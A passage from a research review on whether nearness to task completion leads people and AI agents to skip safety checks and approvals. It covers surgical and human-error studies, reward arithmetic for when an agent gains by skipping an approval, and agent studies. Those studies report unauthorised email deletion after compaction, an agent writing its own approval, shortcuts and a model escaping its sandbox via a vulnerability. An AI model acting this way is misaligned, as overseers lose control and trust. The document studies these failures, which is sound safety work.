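| Nepal, 267 operations | Full completion | 55.4% | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Vogts and colleagues | Teams that did this part | 99% | 94% | 2% |

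Only some of these rows show a decline toward the end, and even the dip in the 860 Chinese operations depends on which checks count as required. The observers scored the WHO's items, but China's official checklist leaves out five of them, including two of the sign-out's five items. Without the five omitted items, average compliance works out at about 98% for the sign-in, 78% for the time-out and 98% for the sign-out. Teams almost always counted the instruments and labelled the specimens, but they discussed concerns about the patient's recovery, which the official list omits, in only 28% of operations.

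In *Implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist in Switzerland*, a survey of perceived compliance, 45.2% of respondents said that teams never or rarely completed the sign-out, compared with 4.5% for the sign-in. But only about half of the respondents' checklists had a sign-out section, which affects this comparison.

Checklist completion also depends on who is in the room. *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality* covers 5,145 urgent bowel operations, of which 62 had incomplete checklists. The most common gap was a missing sign-out alone, in 24 cases. When cases with two missing parts are included, however, the time-out was missing more often than the sign-out (31 times versus 27). The most frequent reason was an absent team member, usually the surgeon. By contrast, *Insights Into the Assessment of WHO-Recommended Practices Based on Surgical Operations*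 reports the highest compliance at sign-out and attributes this to nurses doing it before they move the patient to recovery.

Supervision can also affect how much of the checklist staff complete. One of the five hospitals that Tan and colleagues observed had a roving inspection team with the power to impose penalties, and its staff completed nearly every item. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* compared two rounds of an audit in Sudan and found the largest gains in the time-out and sign-out. So completion of the sign-out can improve, and its place at the end of the operation is only one of several things that affect it.

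### The original left in the copier

People sometimes make a photocopy and leave the original in the machine. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, call this a postcompletion error, which means forgetting a step that remains after the main goal is met. Their example is leaving a bank card in a cash machine after taking the money. The person knows the card has to come out and usually remembers to take it.

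Byrne and Bovair attribute the error to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. While the person is waiting for the money, the goal of getting it helps them remember the related steps. Once the money arrives, that goal is complete and no longer helps them remember to take the card. If they are thinking about something else, they may forget to take it.

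If this is right, people should make the error more often when they have more to remember or less memory capacity. Byrne and Bovair tested this with a computer game in which players destroyed an enemy ship and then had to switch off a tracking device. Some players also had to recall letters while they played. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) reports that players with a large memory capacity and no letters to recall forgot to switch off the device about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for players with a small capacity and letters to recall.

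Later experiments with the same game also suggest that the error comes from memory more than motivation. Praise, criticism and retraining worked no better than practice alone. A visual cue just before the final step eliminated the error, but a cue earlier in the task made no reliable difference. The error also disappeared when the researchers redesigned the game so that players had to switch off the device before they could complete the task.

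Li and colleagues then compared how often people forgot the last step with how often they made other mistakes. In their analysis, 31 people each made 11 batches of doughnuts on a simulated machine and had to clean it after every batch. Without interruptions, people forgot to clean it 8.6% of the time, while they did the main stages in the wrong order only 0.6% of the time. When a 75-second interruption came just before the cleaning step, they forgot it 29.8% of the time. An interruption earlier in the batch had almost no effect on how often they forgot.

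Interruptions were also harmful before the end of the task. An interruption just before one of the main stages raised the rate of ordering mistakes to 22.6%. Li and colleagues favor the explanation that each step reminds people of the next one, and an interruption at any point disrupts this sequence of reminders.

The most common mistake came near the start. People had to select each part of the machine with a switch before using it, and they forgot to do this for the first part in about a third of batches, twice the overall rate for forgetting to clean. People may overlook both steps because neither feels like a natural part of making doughnuts. So a late position wasn't the only thing that made a step easy to forget in this experiment.

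### Tiredness and the wish to go home

People near the end of a job have often been working for a long time. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) tracked hand hygiene among more than 4,000 hospital caregivers. Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points from the start to the end of a typical 12-hour shift. It fell more when the work was more intense and improved after longer breaks between shifts, as one would expect if tiredness were the cause.

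A caregiver visits many patients in a shift, so the decline can't come from nearness to the end of any one visit. It could still come from nearness to the end of the shift. When every shift lasts 12 hours, someone who has worked 11 hours always has one left, so the effects of time worked and time left are hard to separate in the data.

Ibáñez and Toffel (2020) come closer to separating tiredness from the wish to finish in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, a study of food-safety inspectors. Inspectors reported fewer violations the more inspections they had already done that day, which could be due to tiredness. They also reported fewer when an inspection was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time, which looks more like a wish to go home. An inspector in that position is near the end of the workday but may have only just started the inspection, so the finding doesn't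 show what happens as an inspection nears completion.

It's unclear how strong the effects of tiredness are in general. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* (Soukup, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which cancer specialists made better decisions about the patients they discussed early in a meeting, and in which the quality of endoscopies declined over successive procedures. But estimates pooled from mostly laboratory studies vary widely. One analysis found an average performance loss of 0.62 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and another found only 0.17.

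### What it costs to turn back

People may continue a task because of the effort they have already put in, even though stopping wouldn't recover it. Economists call this the sunk-cost effect. It is easy to mistake for an effect of being close to finishing, because people near the end of a task have usually put in a lot of effort too.

Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, examined how people respond to a goal they have failed to reach. Students had one minute to find a certain share of the "a"s in a text. Those who fell short could divide two more minutes between the old goal and a new one. Students who had chosen the old goal themselves gave it 71% of that time, those who had been assigned it by the researchers gave it 60%, and those who had taken it over after someone else failed to reach it gave it 51%.

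Only the difference between 71% and 51% was statistically significant. Comparing the 60% and 51% groups is the better test of sunk cost, because neither group had chosen the goal and only the 60% group had worked on it, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about attachment to a goal of one's own than about wasted effort. It also didn't vary how close people were to finishing.

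Turning back can also have drawbacks, which may be greatest near the end. In the Dallas study, pilots who flew around a storm within 25 km of the airport flew much longer routes on average, while detours farther out added very little distance. Going around can also be dangerous. Crews told Blajev and Curtis that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

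Rhoda and Pawlak describe several occasions when storms filled the escape routes before landings stopped. After the first pilot broke off an approach, several aircraft turned sharply and flew into very heavy rain, and some into microbursts, which are violent downdraughts. A pilot who foresees this may have a good reason to land. So the fact that people often press on near a goal doesn't prove that they are biased, though they may still be breaking a rule.

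The 1996 Everest disaster is a popular example of people who came too close to a goal to give it up. Eight climbers died in a storm that May, after several had continued toward the summit later in the day than was prudent. Exhaustion, thin air, delays on the route and the money clients had paid could all have contributed. The story is famous partly because people died, and climbers who take the same risk in good weather attract little attention. Some clients turned back short of the summit that day.

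### Which checks are most exposed

Steps that remain after the main goal is met are most clearly at risk of being skipped, especially when nothing stops people from walking away. The doughnut experiment largely separates this effect from tiredness, because the cleaning step came at the end of each of 11 short batches, spread across the whole session. In hospitals, the sign-out fits the pattern only some of the time, and staff can do it as well as the sign-in when they treat it as part of moving the patient.

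Checks that could send people back just before they reach the goal are also at risk of being skipped, as the go-around figures show, but the causes are much harder to separate here. Of these studies, only the thunderstorm study compares the same choice at different distances from the goal, and the drawbacks of a detour, the traffic ahead and the view of the storm all changed with the distance. None of the field studies varied the remaining work while holding hours worked, time pressure and the drawbacks of turning back constant. Nearness to a goal could plausibly be enough to make professionals skip checks, but the field evidence doesn't establish that it is.

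## Why nearness might change an AI agent's choices

An AI agent might skip more checks near the end of a task because, in training, a late check reduced its reward more than an early one. It might also be imitating the people whose writing it learned from, even though it lacks some of their reasons for taking shortcuts, such as being tired or wanting to go home. In either case, the agent would also need some idea of how close the end is.

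### What a check costs early and late

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more. Suppose an agent earns a reward $R$ for completing a task. Some training methods multiply a reward by a discount $g$, a number between 0 and 1, for every step that passes before it arrives. With $d$ steps left, the reward is worth $g^d R$. A check that takes $k$ extra steps lowers this to $g^{d+k} R$, so the check costs

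$$g^d R - g^{d+k} R = g^d R\,(1 - g^k).$$

With a reward of $R = 100$ and a per-step discount factor of $g = 0.95$, a two-step check lowers the reward's discounted value by about 1.3 when 40 steps remain and by about 8.8 when two remain. The delay is the same in both cases, but it takes away less early in the task because the reward is already heavily discounted.

The agent's best choice also depends on the penalty for skipping. If skipping immediately deducts 4 points, the agent earns more by doing the check when 18 or more steps remain and by skipping it when 17 or fewer remain, so that switch would be a nearness effect.

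The effect disappears if $g = 1$, because $1 - g^k$ is then zero and a delay doesn't reduce the reward's value at any distance. It also disappears if the same discount applies to the penalty. For example, a reviewer might inspect the finished work and deduct $P$ points. Skipping then earns $g^d (R - P)$ and checking earns $g^{d+k} R$, so skipping is better when $R(1 - g^k) > P$, which doesn't depend on the distance $d$. With these numbers, the agent gains by skipping whenever $P$ is below 9.75, whether it has 40 steps left or two.

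An approval differs from a delay because the approver may refuse. Suppose a refusal has probability $a$ and ends the task, and the agent gets each of the $d$ remaining steps right with probability $q$. If finishing earns a reward $R$, the expected reward is $q^d R$ without the check and $(1-a)\,q^d R$ with it, so the check lowers the expected reward by $a q^d R$. For $a = 0.1$, $q = 0.97$ and $R = 100$, this reduction is about 3.0 at 40 steps and 9.4 at two steps, even without discounting. An agent with 40 steps to go has only a 30% chance of finishing, so it loses less on average from a refusal.

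| Check, with a reward of 100 | Cost with 40 steps left | Cost with 2 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step delay, $g = 0.95$ | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Two-step delay, $g = 0.99$ | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Two-step delay, $g = 1$ | 0 | 0 |
| 10% chance of ending the task, $q = 0.97$, no discounting | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| 10% chance of ending the task, $q = 0.999$, no discounting | 9.6 | 10.0 |

These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured them in an agent. In this example, the loss from a possible refusal rises toward the end of a task even without discounting, so agents nearing completion may be more likely to skip checks that can end the task than checks that only delay it. The rise should shrink as agents become more reliable. At $q = 0.999$ the loss is high throughout and barely changes, so such an agent might skip approvals just as readily at the start.

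An agent that followed this pattern could be rational. It has more to lose from a refusal near the end, and its choice would fit the reward it learned from, so the fault might lie in that reward. A company requires approval because releasing a faulty product is worse than releasing nothing, yet in the calculation, the agent earns the full $R$ even for releases that the approver would have refused. If those releases earned no reward, the agent would lose nothing from a justified refusal.

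If a grader deducts points only from completed tasks, the expected penalty shrinks by the same factor $q^d$, so distance cancels out again. A nearness effect therefore requires a penalty that doesn't depend on finishing, such as an immediate deduction or a steady reluctance, acquired in other training, to break rules.

### How developers reward agents

Discounting is rare in practice. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount to 1. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, describe the standard recipe for agents, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and each attempt earns one reward at the end. A common method called GRPO then gives every turn in attempt $i$ the same credit,

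$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. Neither the number of turns nor the position of a check appears in the formula, so a harmless delay costs nothing. A refusal still does, because an attempt that stops early earns no reward for completion. Over many attempts, the advantage of skipping an approval would follow the $a q^d R$ pattern.

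Some methods do discount, such as the turn-by-turn scheme in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025). Ma and colleagues tested a discount of 0.95 on AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents complete by operating several applications. Agents trained with it took fewer turns than agents trained with GRPO, by 9% for the smallest of three models and 20% for the next. They also completed fewer tasks than agents trained with the same method without discounting, by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points across the three sizes. The losses were mostly on medium and hard tasks, where the agents had learned to skip necessary steps.

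Two other experiments also show that discounting can make agents less thorough. In *GEM* (2025), a model guessing a hidden number used fewer turns when the discount factor was smaller. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), agents took more steps and gathered more information before a final decision as the factor rose from 0.5 to 1. But these results concern the total length of a run, so they don't show whether agents cut late steps more than early ones.

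Developers who want shorter runs more often penalise length directly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose penalty grows with its total tokens, tool calls and turns, though more slowly as the total rises. A check adds the same amount to that total wherever it comes in the run, so this penalty gives the agent no more reason to skip a late check than an early one.

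The penalty in *FrogNano* (2026), another coding agent, applies only to successful attempts, which brings back a small nearness effect. If a check lowers the reward for a successful attempt by 2 points, it lowers the expected reward by $2q^d$, where $q$ is the chance of getting through each step without failing and $d$ is the number of steps left. With $q = 0.97$, the reduction is 0.6 points with 40 steps left and 1.9 points with two left.

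FrogNano's training also halves the reward when an agent solves a task but hits a limit on time, turns or tokens. A short check could then halve the reward, but only because little budget remains. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) don't discount rewards, so any pressure to finish early comes from the budget and the penalties for exceeding it. One of the rewards they compared, based on the training of Kimi K3, gives −1 to every attempt that goes over budget, so a delay lowers the reward only if it pushes the agent past the limit.

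Rewards for partial progress work against a nearness effect. Ma and colleagues' method reruns a task's acceptance tests after every turn and rewards the agent for each additional test that passes. An agent that has to stop keeps the progress rewards it has already earned, so it forgoes fewer of them by stopping late than by stopping early. It still risks losing the final reward for success, and asking for approval earns nothing directly unless a test checks for it.

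The Composer 2 report also mentions a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. This could discourage an agent from skipping an approval if the approval is on its list. If the list contains only building and deploying, the penalty adds to the pressure to finish.

We shouldn't expect any agent to follow these formulas closely, because training favors whatever behavior earned rewards on the training tasks, many of which may have involved no approvals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the models tested didn't fully use their abilities to pursue the goal they were given, especially when they had to gather information. Motivational prompts made only a moderate difference. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that language models choose actions by calculating expected reward.

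### Copying people

A model learns from human writing before developers train it to act as an agent, and some of that writing describes people rushing through the last steps of a job. The model could therefore reproduce the human goal gradient even if no reward encouraged it. But the same writing includes safety manuals and advice to check work before handing it in. People don't consistently cheat more near the end, so it isn't clear what a model that imitated them accurately would do. The available experiments test related habits instead, mainly sticking with failing plans and taking risks to reach a goal.

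Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini keeps investing in a failing plan. In a classic version of this experiment, a person playing an executive funds one of two company divisions, learns how it performed, and then divides another $20 million between the two divisions. People are most likely to favor a failing division when they chose it themselves. The model instead gave less on average to a failing division it had chosen ($4.65 million) than to one a predecessor had chosen ($5.18 million). It gave successful divisions about $14 million in both cases.

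Other settings produced much more commitment. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they stuck with the failing plan in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy only advised the other. In another test, the prompt described a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. The model gave that division 69% of the available money on average. But the executive also held stock options tied to the division, so the model may have favored it out of ordinary self-interest within the role.

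Barkett and colleagues list perceived nearness to completion among the known reasons people persist with failing projects, but they didn't vary it. Their results for a model deciding alone also conflict with a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues, cited in *CogBias* (2026). In that study, models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned money already spent, even though abandoning them had the higher expected value.

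Having a goal can make models take more risk. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play an investment game in which every gamble lost money on average and the player could leave at any time. Telling a model to set its own profit target raised the share of games ending in bankruptcy from about 19% to 36%, while telling it to maximise reward had no clear effect by itself. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 33 percentage points across models, so the average is a poor estimate for any single model.

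Models given a goal-setting prompt also raised their target during play in almost half the games, compared with 11–17% of games without the prompt. A model that keeps raising its target may never get close to it. The experiment compared whole games with and without a self-set goal, so it doesn't show whether models gambled more as they approached a target.

Lee and colleagues also showed models an example game in which the player kept raising the stakes. This increased bankruptcy in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. Copying an example in the prompt therefore explains little of the risk-taking, but the test doesn't rule out habits the models learned from their original training text.

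*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against simple imitation. The study compared 175 people with five models in a game where players chose which of six potions to learn to brew. People explored the options gradually, and their approaches varied from person to person. Most models either kept repeating one recipe they had solved or performed surprisingly badly. Even Centaur, which its developers had trained further on data from psychology experiments, didn't match the human pattern. Prompts describing the human participants, who were university students, helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only a little.

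The potion game tests how a model chooses goals rather than how carefully it behaves near one, so a model could differ from people in the game and still hurry through the end of a release. But the results vary so much between models and prompts that a goal gradient in people is weak grounds for predicting one in an agent.

### Knowing how near the end is

Agents usually have to estimate how much work is left, so any nearness effect depends on those estimates.

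In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates by first recording complete runs without a spending limit. They then replayed each run, stopping at every turn except the last to ask the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. Its answers couldn't affect the original run because the questions came in separate replays. The study covered five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, information search, software repair and warehouse management.

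In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. In successful software repairs, the true remaining cost fell within the model's predicted range only 6.5% of the time for the least accurate model and 44.3% for the most accurate. In runs that eventually failed, models still judged success feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

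An agent with this bias would act as though the end were closer than it is. In the discounting example, a two-step check lowers the discounted reward by 5.8 points when ten steps remain, but an agent that expected only two more steps would put the loss at 8.8. A nearness effect could therefore appear in the middle of a task, or in a run that will never succeed. The bias could also hide the effect, because an agent that believes from the start that it is almost done may hardly change its behavior when it really is.

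Lin and colleagues mostly measured remaining tokens, which aren't the same as remaining steps. The researchers also asked the models for estimates, whereas an agent in the middle of a release might never make one.

More evidence suggests that agents react to a limit they think is close. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise figures for these wrong estimates. Anthropic later reported this "context anxiety" in the same model.

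Cognition found that the model behaved normally when the company enabled a window of one million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000. This suggests that the model's belief about its limit caused the shortcuts, since the work hadn't become easier. The post gives no figures for how often the shortcuts occurred or how much they decreased. The belief was also about how many tokens remained, not how much work remained.

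Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured context anxiety using the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and the shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The researchers gave six models puzzles with up to 12 disks, all within the models' token limits. They used other language models to detect statements that a solution would exceed the model's capacity.

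Estimates of the tokens required were about 24% too high in responses with such anxious statements and 19% too low in responses without them. The anxious responses were also 15.3 percentage points less accurate after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Correct anxious responses were 54% longer. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) made the statements less common.

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that overestimating the work leads models to give up. This is hard to establish because they asked for each estimate after the model had finished its answer. A model that had just abandoned a puzzle as too long might give a high estimate for that reason.

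An agent that overestimates the remaining work would believe it is further from completion than it is, which should weaken any nearness effect. Such overestimates seem to conflict with the optimism Lin and colleagues found, but they asked about the resources still needed, while the puzzle study asked about an answer the model had already given.

The two accounts of context anxiety also describe different behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted Cognition's report, but only 10.7% of the model's failures on the puzzle involved giving up over a supposed lack of capacity, compared with 73.4% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. This may be because Cognition's coding sessions ran long enough to fill the context window, while each puzzle started with an almost empty one.

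## The rival explanation that agents lose track of earlier rules

The agent in the release example reads at step 2 that a human must approve any deployment, and it deploys at step 38. In between, it reads build logs, test results and release notes that never mention approval. The rule may have little influence on the agent after all that text, or the harness may have compacted the history and left the rule out. Either could cause the agent to skip approval near the end of the task, even if being near the end had no effect.

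This explanation is easier to test than proximity to completion because researchers can lengthen an agent's history or delete a rule without changing the task, and several groups have done so.

### A forgotten backup

Shen and colleagues built a benchmark called SCARBench from 103 scenarios involving files, email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. In each scenario, the user sets a task with a safety condition, such as backing up a data file before deleting it. Later, the user asks the agent to resume the task.

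Each scenario has four versions, for a total of 412 instances. The history before the final request is either short or long, and the request either repeats the condition from the history or omits it. Each model attempted every instance five times. The table gives the percentage of unsafe completions, in which the agent finished the task but broke the condition.

| Model | Short, repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, repeated | Long, not repeated | Strict measure |
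|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 8.5 |

For GPT-5.5, neither a long history nor an unrepeated condition increased unsafe completions alone, but together they raised the rate from 1.0% to 12.4%. The agent rarely skipped the backup after a short history, even when the user didn't mention it again, which suggests that it didn't take the user's silence to mean the backup was no longer wanted.

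The strict measure is the share of matched long-history pairs in which the agent finished safely with the condition repeated and unsafely without it. For GPT-5.5, this share was 11.5% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). The measure is less demanding than it sounds. GPT-5.5 finished safely in 88.7% of long runs with the condition repeated and unsafely in 12.4% of those without it, so unrelated runs would produce such a pair about 11.0% of the time (0.887 × 0.124). The stronger evidence is that the rate of unsafe finishes was 1.0% with the condition repeated, compared with 12.4% without it.

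The agent had the same work left in all four versions, so proximity to completion can't explain the difference. Pressure to finish is also an unlikely cause, because a backup takes one extra tool call and doesn't prevent the deletion.

The "long" histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, less than 1% of the largest context windows. They were also small talk on unrelated subjects, such as Kyoto's authors and Bauhaus architecture, whereas an agent preparing a release mostly reads about the release. The test therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of changing the subject, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that it shows forgetting inside the model.

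### How other text could dilute a rule

A language model gives each token in its context a score, and a higher score means more influence on what the model writes next. Shen and colleagues use this to describe how a rule could lose influence while remaining visible. If $S$ is the set of tokens that state the rule, $R$ is the set of all other tokens and $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the rule's share of the model's attention is

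$$A = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i \in S} e^{z_i} + \sum_{i \in R} e^{z_i}}.$$

If every token had the same attention score, a 20-token rule would get 1% of the attention in a 2,000-token context and 0.1% in a 20,000-token one. Real models can give important tokens much higher scores, so the rule's share doesn't have to fall as text accumulates. Shen and colleagues present this dilution only as a possible mechanism.

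*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) describes an experiment whose results are consistent with dilution. Models read eight formatting rules at turn 2 of a debugging session, then wrote an incident report between turns 5 and 25. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. The reporting task was the same at every turn, so nearness to completion can't explain this decline either.

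Failures rose with the number of tokens in the context but not with the number of turns. The content of the added text also mattered, since in two other models descriptions of cloud software tools caused more failures than slightly longer descriptions of monitoring tools. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules.

Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them reliably, and hasn't tested whether agents lose track of real security rules at the same rate. The contrast between bans and requirements may not hold generally either, because SCARBench's conditions all require an action, such as making a backup, and agents still overlooked them.

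### Many chances to slip

Longer runs can be riskier even if the agent never forgets anything, simply because they contain more opportunities to break a rule. If the violation hazard is always $e$, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ opportunities is

$$1 - (1-e)^n.$$

If an agent has the same 1% chance of breaking a rule at every opportunity, it has a 9.6% chance of breaking one at least once in 10 opportunities and a 63.4% chance in 100. So finding more violations in long runs than in short ones doesn't show that agents become less careful, either over time or near the finish. To show that, a study has to compare the chance of a violation at early and late opportunities.

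In the formula, $n$ is the number of opportunities, not steps, so an agent that needs one approval in a thousand steps has $n = 1$. Shen and colleagues prove that if the hazard varies but never falls below $e$, the formula gives a lower bound on the total risk. The proof doesn't require the agent's choices to be independent.

They also show an agent that keeps getting opportunities to break a rule will certainly break one eventually if the hazard stays above some fixed positive level. But if the hazard shrinks fast enough, the agent may never break one. For example, if the hazard starts at 50% and halves at each opportunity, the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking a rule. Restating the rules or clearing the context could also lower the hazard, so the formula doesn't mean that every long-running agent will eventually break a rule.

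### Rules missing from the summary

Compaction can remove a rule from the context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

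The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the instruction to wait, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. The 100 sessions came from only 20 different summaries, so these rates are less certain than they look.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar split with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in the full history, but after one compaction, models broke rules in 30% of runs. Across a wider set of compacted histories, including some with text planted to disturb the summary, models broke the rule in 0% of runs when it survived and 38% when it didn't. Models that never received the rules took the forbidden action in 47% of runs. An agent whose summary dropped a rule may therefore just be acting as it would if it had never received the rule.

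Chen also tested whether length alone caused violations, using the model GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and putting the rule back into the same summary returned the rate to zero. This seems to conflict with SCARBench, where the newer GLM-5.2 overlooked conditions in histories of similar length. One possible reason is that Chen's rules were standing policies, while SCARBench's were conditions attached to a single task.

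Violations of company rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms. Models tend to refuse to reveal a customer's personal data even without a rule against it, but without one they have no basis for inferring that a particular company requires approval before deployment.

A rule's position in the history also affects whether it survives. Wang and colleagues placed rules at different points in 100,000-token histories. When one summariser condensed records of agents using tools, 36% of rules survived if they came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. The release agent's approval rule comes at step 2, near the start, where rules were most likely to be lost.

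*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied more capable models on longer tasks. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: they could not copy the original, use the internet or base their version on the original code. On average, summaries had lost about one of these rules by the first compaction and two by the tenth, despite instructions in the harness to keep constraints. The loss differed greatly between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

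Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its own files what it is building, but many safeguards, such as a requirement to ask permission, may not appear in those files.

Compaction can explain violations only in runs long enough to trigger it. In tasks that lasted hours, three of the models, with thresholds of 380,000 tokens, compacted their history an average of 0.7 to 2 times per run. A 40-step release might finish before the first compaction, so the explanation applies better to jobs that run for a day.

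### Following earlier behavior

An agent can also stray from an instruction because of its own earlier actions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models from 2024 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The agents' lasting goal was to reduce carbon emissions, but they first had to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 trading quarters. Most were worse at returning to the original goal after a longer profit phase, which the researchers call goal drift. Across 240 simulations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested less in low-emission stocks than in its baseline runs, but it failed to sell many of its old stocks in the hardest version.

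To test whether distance from the instruction caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower for almost every model and hardly grew with length. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's responses with meaningless sentences. The agents did worse as the context contained more of these sentences, as expected if they were copying earlier responses.

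The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations between the two kinds of failure weren't statistically significant. They also advise against using the test to compare newer models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. Still, the evidence raises the possibility that an agent that has run 35 commands without asking anyone will run the next one without asking too. The length of the run would then matter even when the agent hadn't lost track of the rule, and reminding it of the rule might not be enough.

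Long contexts can also change how often models refuse harmful requests, even though refusing doesn't depend on remembering a rule from the conversation. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to such requests. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% as the padding grew, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but to half the original rate according to the main text.

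These results don't support a general decline in caution. Grok 4 Fast could also no longer complete harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate may be part of a wider breakdown. But for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding between the request and the response harmed performance more than padding before the request, which fits the idea that distance from an instruction matters.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. It gave no figures, but the report shows that the problem isn't confined to small or old models.

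### Distance from the rule or from the finish

If losing track of a rule causes late violations, repeating the rule should remove them. Repetition removed almost all of them for GPT-5.5 in SCARBench, but in the inbox experiment a reminder only cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. The reminder came only once, in the first message after compaction, so the agent could have lost track of it again. But in at least two of the 13 sessions, the agent seems to have remembered that it needed approval. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In the other, it asked for confirmation and started deleting in the same turn.

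If this explanation is right, distance from the rule should also matter, but distance from the finish should not. SCARBench and Gamage's experiment confirm the first prediction, since they changed the history and kept the remaining work the same. Neither varied the remaining work while keeping the history the same, so neither can show that nearness to the finish has no effect of its own. The before-and-after comparison in the inbox experiment is even harder to interpret, because by the time of compaction the agent had probably read much of the inbox and was closer to finishing.

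Losing track of rules can't explain violations that come soon after the agent has read the rule, and these are common in tests where an obstacle blocks the task. Even in the long runs that Salle and colleagues studied, cheating began before the first compaction. They suggest that cheating may instead cause the agent to lose the rule, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to include the rule in its summary.

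Forgetting only partly explains a case that OpenAI describes. A model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model may have lost track of the first instruction, but that wouldn't explain why it spent an hour finding a vulnerability that let it out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access.

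## The rival explanation that obstacles and pressure to finish cause violations

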